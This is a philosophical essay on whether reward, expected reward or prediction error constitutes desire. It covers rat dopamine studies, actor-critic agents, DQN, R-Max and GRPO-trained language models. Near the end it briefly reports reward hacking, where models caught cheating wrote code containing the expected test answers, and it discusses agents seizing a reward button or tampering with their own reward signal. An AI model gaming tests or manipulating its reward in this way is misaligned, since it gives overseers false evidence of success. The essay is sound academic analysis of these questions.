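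An earlier experiment by Berridge's group gives some evidence that the brain does this. *"Wanting" what was never "liked"* (Bownds 2009) describes pathways in a rat's ventral pallidum, a region below the striatum, that fire in response to a cue for sugar but not to a cue for intense salt. When the rat first meets the salt cue in a depleted state, the pathways fire for it too. In the 2013 experiment, the depleted rats also had more activity in the ventral tegmentum, the nucleus accumbens and the orbitofrontal cortex. Measures of activity don't reveal the calculation behind it, but these results are consistent with the brain computing the value on the spot.

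With this repair, Pober's theory gives the right answer, because the depleted rat's reward system now predicts that salt will be rewarding. He would only have to give up the assumption that the system's values come from past encounters. But the repair also weakens his main argument, that the received-reward part of the system acts too late to motivate anyone. In the salt experiment, the sensitivity that would make the taste rewarding seems to affect the rat before it tastes anything. If the brain uses the same rule to value salt when it is tasted and when it is expected, a reward theorist can say that this rule is the standing desire and that it produces the new expectation when the lever appears.

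Whether it is the same rule is an empirical question. An addict's brain might assign a drug a high value when he expects it and a low value when he gets it. The two theories would then imply different things about his desires, as they do about Homer's.

Either way, the rat's desire for salt comes and goes with its sodium level. A defender of standing desires can say that the rat always wanted to have salt if it became depleted, much as people who aren't hungry now still want not to go hungry. This makes the desire stable, but gives it a content that no rat could represent until it had been depleted.

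### "Wanting" and "liking"

Berridge and Robinson explain addiction and salt appetite by proposing that dopamine gives rewards and their cues a motivational pull, which they call incentive salience. Berridge also calls it "wanting", in quotation marks to distinguish it from ordinary wanting. "Liking" is the pleasure of getting the reward. Learning what predicts what is a third process, and the brain combines what it has learned with the body's current state to produce "wanting".

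Berridge separated the two by studying the faces of rats as they tasted things. According to Redish, changing a rat's dopamine affected how hard it worked for a reward but not its expressions of pleasure, whereas changing its opioid signals affected the expressions. Holton and Berridge add that people whose dopamine systems are suppressed, by a drug or by Parkinson's disease, rate sugar just as pleasant as other people do, and that raising people's dopamine doesn't raise their ratings of pleasure. If so, dopamine doesn't cause "liking", which counts against Schroeder's claim that the dopamine signal normally causes pleasure. He could reply that these findings concern the pleasure of tastes, and that pleasure at good news may be different.

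Redish saw no conflict between incentive salience and his model. In 2004 he suggested that an action has high incentive salience when it leads to a state of much greater value than the present one. Learning such values requires an accurate error signal, so dopamine would be needed to acquire "wanting" but would not itself be "wanting". The salt experiment counts against that proposal in its original form, because the rats' attraction changed without new learning. Berridge, as quoted by the podcast Hear This Idea (2020), accepts that dopamine neurons follow the temporal-difference model when new learning alone determines a reward's value. The two accounts may therefore conflict only when hunger, a drug or some other change in the body alters the value of a reward the animal already knows about.

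### Whether "wanting" is desire

Holton and Berridge explain addiction by pathologically intense desires. They argue against explaining it by habit, because people act on habits mostly when their attention is elsewhere, but an addict is in most danger when thinking hard about the drug. An addict also differs from Radioman, who has only a disposition to turn on radios. The addict craves the drug, notices signs of it everywhere and may go to great trouble to get it. Most people would say that he wants it, even if he expects no pleasure from it and sees nothing good in it.

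By their own description, though, an addict's "wanting" behaves unlike most desires. People weigh a wish to see the Pyramids against their other wishes when deciding what to do. An addictive desire works more like an intention, which leads to action unless something stops it. It also persists when the addict learns that he will lose his family and his job if he acts on it.

The salt rats suggest another difference. They gnawed the lever, although gnawing it does not produce salt. If "wanting" is desire, then the rats seem to have wanted the lever, which repeats the simple prediction-error view's mistake about the light. It is better to say that they wanted salt and that some of its attraction transferred to its cue. But then what they wanted depends on what they had learned the lever led to, not only on what had acquired incentive salience.

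"Wanting" is therefore a good candidate for one kind of occurrent desire. It is active at the right time, it moves the animal to act, and it changes with the body's state, as appetites do. It can't be the whole of desire, because standing desires require a lasting state that makes a thing attractive when it comes to mind. Schroeder and Pober both propose such a state.

Berridge's work is more threatening to the claim that desire is essentially tied to learning. *The role of dopamine in the accumbens core* (Saunders and Robinson, 2012) describes a dispute in which some researchers think dopamine provides the error signal for learning, while others think animals can learn about rewards without dopamine but need it to find the cues attractive. Learning and attraction are hard to separate in experiments because they tend to change together. If dopamine mainly makes things attractive, then the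 system Schroeder picked out as the common cause of action and feeling is primarily a system for motivation. He would have to explain why desire should be defined by learning rather than by the attraction that moves people to act.

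## Which signal would count in an artificial actor-critic agent

Reward, expected reward and prediction error are hard to separate in a brain, but an artificial agent's programmers can print out each one at every step, or delete any of them and see what the agent does without it. Reward theories don't require dopamine, so they should have definite implications for such agents too.

### Tan's pole-balancer

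In a 2019 senior thesis at Brown University, Tan argued that a simple actor-critic agent could already have desires. The agent's task, CartPole, is to push a cart forwards or backwards so that a pole hinged upright on it doesn't fall.

An agent can constitute something as a reward only if it can represent that thing, so Tan needs a theory of representation and takes one from Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). On this theory, a system's internal states have content if the system reliably brings about some outcome in varied conditions, does so because of a stabilising process such as natural selection or learning from feedback, and succeeds by using correlations between its internal states and the world.

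A trained pole-balancer seems to qualify. It keeps the pole up whichever way the pole tips, whereas a device that always pushed the cart to the right would succeed only if the hinge stopped the pole from tipping left. The pole-balancer learned to do this from feedback, so its success isn't luck, unlike that of a ball that bounces around a box until it drops out through a hole. Its learning exploits the correlation between the prediction error and the gap between actual and expected reward.

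Tan considers whether the error might instead represent the difference between the actual reward and the true average reward. Tan rejects this because an accurate estimate needs no correction when a single reward differs from the average. But the learning rule changes the estimate anyway. If an action yields a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability and the agent correctly expects an average of 1, every error is +1 or −1, and every error moves the estimate. There is a better argument for Tan's conclusion, which uses an inaccurate estimate. If the action always yields a reward of 1 and the agent expects 0, the reward equals the true average, but the error is 1, and the agent needs that error to learn.

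The last step is to show that r contributes to a positive learning signal, one that makes the agent better at getting more of the same. In the agent's error, r is added and the expected reward is subtracted, so an unexpectedly high r makes the agent more likely to repeat its action. If the signs were reversed, the agent would learn to prefer actions that produce a lower r than expected. Tan concludes that the agent constitutes r as a reward and can therefore have desires.

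This argument locates desire in the reward input, r. The prediction error helps show that the agent has representations, but r is what the agent treats as a reward. Schroeder's theory concerns desires that something be the case, such as that the pole stay up, but r is a number. Tan therefore needs r to represent something about the pole, because otherwise the agent wants only the number.

### An agent that always gets a reward of 1

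Tan simplifies the actor-critic design in two ways. The error is r − V, without the term γV(s′) for newly expected reward, and the critic passes its estimates to the actor, which favours the action with the higher estimate.

The agent needs the missing term to learn the task. In the version of CartPole in OpenAI's Gym software, which Tan cites, the agent gets a reward of 1 at every step, including the step at which the pole falls and the episode ends. An agent that used prediction error as Tan defines it would learn to expect 1 from either push in every position, so its errors would shrink to 0 and it would never learn to balance the pole.

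The full error solves this problem. With γ at 0.99 and without Gym's limit on episode length, the correct estimate of future reward is 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100, if the pole never falls. The error at an ordinary step is then 1 + 0.99 × 100 − 100 = 0. If the pole falls, no further reward is due, so the error is 1 + 0 − 100 = −99. The reward at that step is still 1, so the agent learns from the loss of future reward.

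This also undermines Tan's use of the plus sign. In the full error, γV(s′) has a plus sign too, so by Tan's test the agent would constitute a rise in expected reward as a reward, and would want the light as well as the juice. The sign alone can't exclude such cases, though Tan could add Schroeder's condition about continued association to do so.

A reward that never varies also carries no information about the pole, so on Shea's theory r cannot represent the pole as upright. If we measure desire by the difference a thing makes to r, the agent desires another step of any kind, desires an upright pole as a means to that, and is not averse to the fall itself.

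When Barto, Sutton and Anderson used the task in 1983, they gave a reward of 0 until the pole fell and −1 when it did. On the reward theory, their agent would have an aversion to the pole falling. But the same behaviour does best under both reward schemes. If the pole falls on step T, the agent's total discounted reward is 100(1 − 0.99ᵀ) in Gym and −0.99ᵀ⁻¹ in the 1983 version. The Gym total equals 100 plus 99 times the 1983 total, so anything that raises one raises the other.

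So one agent wants more steps and the other is averse to falls, although both ideally learn to push the cart in the same way. The equal-errors result supported the same conclusion about the light and the juice. A reward theorist can accept the difference, because the theory defines desire by how an agent works rather than by what it does. Still, it is odd that such a small choice in setting up an exercise determines what the agent wants.

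Tan's other simplification, that the actor compares expected rewards when it chooses, favours Pober. If it were true, expected reward would move the agent, as Pober's timing argument requires. In the standard design, the critic's estimate exists before the agent acts, but the actor does not use it when choosing. Deleting the critic from a fully trained agent would not change how the agent pushes the cart.

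### What remains when training stops

Engineers often train an agent until it performs well enough, then fix its weights, the stored numbers that determine what it does. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, describes two designs that differ from an actor-critic agent in what they store. DQN, which learned to play Atari games from the screen pixels and the score, stores an estimate of the total reward that would follow each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. R-Max stores one table of where each action leads and another of the expected reward in each state, and it chooses actions by looking several steps ahead.

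| Agent with fixed weights | Reward | Expected reward | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor-critic, with only the actor kept | none | none | none |
| DQN | none | stored for each action | none |
| R-Max | a learned table of rewards | worked out by looking ahead | none |

None of the three computes prediction errors any more, so on the simplest prediction-error view none of them has desires. If desire is expected reward, DQN and R-Max have desires and the bare actor doesn't. Haas's broader theory, on which an organism desires P if it unconsciously assigns either reward or expected value to P, also counts DQN and R-Max as having desires. It covers instrumental desires too, which Schroeder leaves out. But a cue also has expected value, so without some restriction Haas's theory implies that the trained learner wants the light.

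The reward theory gives a less obvious answer. Of these agents, R-Max comes closest to having a reward input, but its table is a learned estimate, not a sensitivity to reward. In most artificial agents, that sensitivity is outside the agent because, as Haas explains, the environment passes the reward to the agent. In CartPole, the simulator turns the state of the pole into a number, so it seems to be the programmer, not the agent, who constitutes something as a reward.

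A reward theorist could count more of the system as part of the agent. Haas notes that "the environment" means whatever the agent can't change at will, and that it often includes parts of the agent's own body. By that standard, an animal's taste buds and perhaps its hypothalamus belong to its environment, but we still count them as parts of the animal. We could count the reward code as part of the pole-balancer during training. But then freezing the weights and deploying only the actor removes part of the agent, which makes it harder to say that its desires survive.

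### Whether a standing desire survives

An agent with fixed weights differs from a person under anaesthetic, who keeps standing desires although nothing is then producing a learning signal. The person still has everything needed to produce the signal and only has to wake up, whereas an actor running alone would need someone to reconnect it to a reward function and a critic. If the possibility of reconnection were enough for a standing desire, almost any program would have desires, because an engineer could attach a reward function to it.

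In an intermediate case, an engineer sets the learning rate to 0 but leaves the rest of the program running. The agent still receives r and computes δ, but nothing changes as a result. Tan holds that a reward creates the potential for learning, which "may or may not happen", so the agent would keep its desires. If the engineer then deletes the code that computes r and δ, the agent behaves just as before, but on the reward theory it has lost every desire it had.

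That is hard to accept if the agent had desires in the first place. A man whose brain injury stopped him from learning from rewards might still look forward to his tea and ask for it when it was late, and few people would deny that he wanted it. Schroeder could answer that the bare actor is different because it acts from habit, and he thinks habits can move people without desire. This seems right about the bare actor, which has only a stored inclination for each position of the pole, but it is less convincing about R-Max, which can work out a route to reward from wherever someone puts it.

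Butlin offers a different reason to think that something survives. His account of agency starts from Dretske's view that an action comes from an internal state whose connection to behaviour the system has learned. He objects that this view is too broad, because AlexNet, a program that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, learned to respond to pictures of pandas but pursues no goal. He adds that the learning must be sensitive to instrumental value, so that the system comes to produce outputs because they help to bring about reward over a whole episode. AlexNet cannot learn this, because its outputs have no effect on the next photograph.

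On this account, a system is an agent because of its history. Butlin considers the alternative that agency requires a present capacity to learn, which would imply that a system stops being an agent when its weights are fixed. He prefers to say that fully trained systems are still agents, since their outputs still result from the right kind of learning. Learning gives them goals in much the way that natural selection gives the heart a function. He accepts that a program trained to imitate such an agent would not itself be an agent, even if it behaved identically.

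Butlin is not offering a theory of desire, and he warns that his "goals" are not what a person has in mind when acting. If we extended his view to desire, it would favour reward over the other two signals, since he explains outputs as persisting because they contributed to reward. That explanation remains true of the bare actor after all three signals are gone. The extended view would also make desire depend on an agent's past, so that even if the imitator happened to have the same weights as the original, only the original would have desires. Schroeder's theory concerns how a creature is organised now, so he couldn't adopt this view without changing his theory.

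Butlin also discusses agents that learn without a temporal-difference error. In Monte Carlo control, the agent waits for an episode to finish, records the total reward that followed each action and averages the totals for that action. The new average can still be written using a prediction error. If an action has brought a total of 4 and then brings 8, the new average is 6, which equals 4 + ½(8 − 4), where 8 − 4 is the error. But the program needn't compute this difference separately, and it seems unlikely that an agent's desires depend on how a programmer chose to calculate an average.

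### Learning without a critic

The subtraction is optional in some methods. In REINFORCE, an early method for training an actor directly, the actor can learn from the reward alone. Suppose it chooses between A, which gives a reward of 1, and B, which gives a reward of 0, and picks each half the time. Its inclination towards A changes by 0.5 times the learning signal when it picks A, and by −0.5 times the signal when it picks B.

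If the signal is the reward itself, the inclination rises by 0.5 after A and by 0 after B, for an average rise of 0.25. If the programmer first subtracts the average reward of 0.5, the signal is 0.5 after A and −0.5 after B. The inclination then rises by 0.25 after either one, so the average rise is still 0.25. Subtracting an expectation makes learning steadier without changing its average direction.

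An actor that learns from raw reward has no expectation and no prediction error, but on average it learns the same thing as an actor that has both. This weakens the argument that desire must be prediction error because only prediction errors can drive learning. A theory on which only one of these actors has desires would make desire depend on whether the actor uses an expectation to reduce noise.

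Some language models learn in a related way, but without a critic. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, described group relative policy optimization in 2024 and used it to train its R1 model, released in January 2025. The model writes several answers to the same question, and a program scores each one, for example 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. To get each answer's learning signal, the training program subtracts the group's average from its score and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary. Scores of 1, 0, 0 and 1 have an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the learning signals are +1, −1, −1 and +1. If all four answers are correct, every signal is 0.

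Other developers have published variants that drop the division or restore a critic. The companies behind the leading closed models reveal little about their training, so outsiders can't tell how many of the models in use in 2026 ever had a critic.

The signal for a correct answer depends on how the other answers turn out. The table shows this for one answer in a group of four.

| Correct answers among the other three | Signal if this answer is correct | Signal if it is wrong | Difference |
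|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | 0 | 1.73 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.58 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 0.58 | −1 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 0 | −1.73 | 1.73 |

If the size of the signal measured desire, the model would want a correct answer very much when its other attempts failed and not at all when they all succeeded. The difference that correctness makes to the signal varies much less, as it did for predicted juice. Without the division, it is 0.75 in every row. It is less than 1 because each answer's score is included in the average that the program subtracts from it. If the average covers only the other three answers, the difference is 1, the same as the reward.

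Expected reward has no obvious place here. The group average takes the place of V, but the training program computes it after the model has finished writing, so it can't guide the answer. The model might still learn to estimate whether its answer is correct, and a defender of Pober could look for that estimate inside the network. But the training method doesn't require the estimate. The signal also doesn't fit Shea's 2012 account of the prediction error as a representation of the learner's expectation, because it compares some rewards with others.

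Butlin thinks that a language model trained only to predict text is not an agent, because its outputs during that training never affect its later inputs. To be an agent, it would need training in which its outputs did affect its later inputs, and some way to evaluate whole sequences of outputs. Group-relative training appears to supply both, since each word the model writes becomes part of its input for the next and the score covers the complete answer. One could object that each answer is a single output to an unrelated question, like a gambler's choice between slot machines, and Butlin denies that systems built for that kind of problem are generally agents. The objection is weaker for models that use tools or hold long conversations, where an early step changes what the model sees later.

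In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, a talk at a 2026 symposium, Sripada calls reinforcement learning algorithms the basis for agency in artificial systems. He illustrates this with a worked answer to a puzzle about how many sisters a boy has.

### Whether trained agents aim at reward

Textbooks often describe an agent's goal as maximizing total reward. Sutton and Barto go further with their reward hypothesis that everything we mean by goals can be well thought of in these terms. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists this hypothesis among the assumptions the field should relax.

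In *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner (2022) argues against a related assumption, that agents trained with reward come to want reward. He imagines training a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to this, such as those for recognising and grasping rubbish. The robot hasn't been thinking about the button, so the presses don't reinforce thoughts about it. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has no particular reason to seize the button and press it. It may even avoid doing so, because the presses would change it into a robot that no longer cared about rubbish.

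This doesn't conflict with Schroeder's theory, on which a creature wants juice, not the reward signal. It is more of a problem for Tan's version, because Tan's agent treats r itself as the reward.

Turner's other argument does create a problem for Schroeder. Suppose a robot gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object it meets in training. Training then favours heading for red things just as strongly as heading for the goal. If someone later puts a red ball elsewhere, the robot may go to it. Reaching the ball would bring no reward, so on the reward theory the robot never wanted it for its own sake. But if the robot has stored a high expected reward for red things, then on Pober's theory it does want the ball, as Homer wanted the Milky Way. If the robot's weights are fixed, the missing reward would not correct that expectation.

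The robot might also have no stored expectation, only an inclination to approach red things. Turner would probably still say that training had given it a value of some kind. But Radioman, too, has only a bare inclination towards radios. Turner's account explains well how reward produces an agent's motives, but it needs a further condition to distinguish a desire from a mere tendency.

Turner limits the argument to agents whose actors learn directly from reward, without planning. It is weaker for an agent like R-Max, which uses a table of rewards to choose each action. Language models raise a different difficulty, because they are trained on text about reward before they are trained with reward. In a later essay, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner concedes that training with reward could then reinforce thoughts about reward, and considers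 reward-seeking more likely than in 2022. But Turner points out that models caught cheating usually do something other than seek reward, such as writing code that contains the expected answers to the tests. This kind of cheating is unsurprising on the reward theory, which implies that a model trained on those tests would want them to pass, if it wanted anything.

### Reward as evidence

In *Evidentialism about Reward*, de Font-Reaulx (2026) argues that philosophers and scientists have given reward two incompatible roles. It has to be simple enough for an innate signal to carry, and it has to be what the agent ultimately tries to achieve. If reward is the signal from food, sex and injury, then love and science are only means to such signals, and the best life would be spent pressing a button that produces them. If reward is the achievement of goals such as proving a theorem, we need to explain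 how people acquire those goals, and learning them seems to require some earlier goal to learn from.

His proposed solution is that the mind's estimates of value are about basic value, and reward signals are only evidence of it. Similarly, a signal from the retina helps the brain represent how far away a tree is, but the representation is about the distance, not the retina. This explains how a person can want a doughnut less after reading that it has 600 calories, without having tasted anything.

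Of the three signals, expected reward fits de Font-Reaulx's proposal best, because the state that moves the agent is an estimate. But de Font-Reaulx and Pober differ on when the estimate is correct. Pober holds that Homer's desire for the Milky Way is mistaken because the bar turns out not to be rewarding, whereas de Font-Reaulx treats the disappointing taste only as evidence of a mistake, which could mislead if, say, Homer has a cold. De Font-Reaulx also departs further from Schroeder than Pober does, by holding that every motivational state aims at the same thing, which leaves no separate intrinsic desires for juice or for a friend's recovery.

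De Font-Reaulx shows that ordinary temporal-difference learning can find the right values if the reward signal matches basic value on average. But if basic value lies in healthy eating and the signal responds to sugar, the learner learns the wrong values. The proposal is difficult to apply to simple artificial agents, because their estimates change in the same way whether we describe the signal as reward or as bad evidence about something else. Suppose a fault in the simulator sends the pole-balancer a signal of 10 whenever the cart touches the edge of the track. If its estimate for touching the edge was 0 and the learning rate is 0.5, the estimate rises to 5 under either description.

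He suggests that a rational agent of the kind he describes would not tamper with its own reward signal, because it would be giving itself misleading evidence. To act on that reason, an agent needs some idea of where its signals come from and when to discount them. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin, 2023) argues that agents which search ahead with a model of their environment are capable of something like acting for reasons, and such an agent might be able to include its own reward signal in the model. The pole-balancer can't do this, so for now nothing in its behaviour or code gives us reason to think it estimates basic value rather than plain reward.
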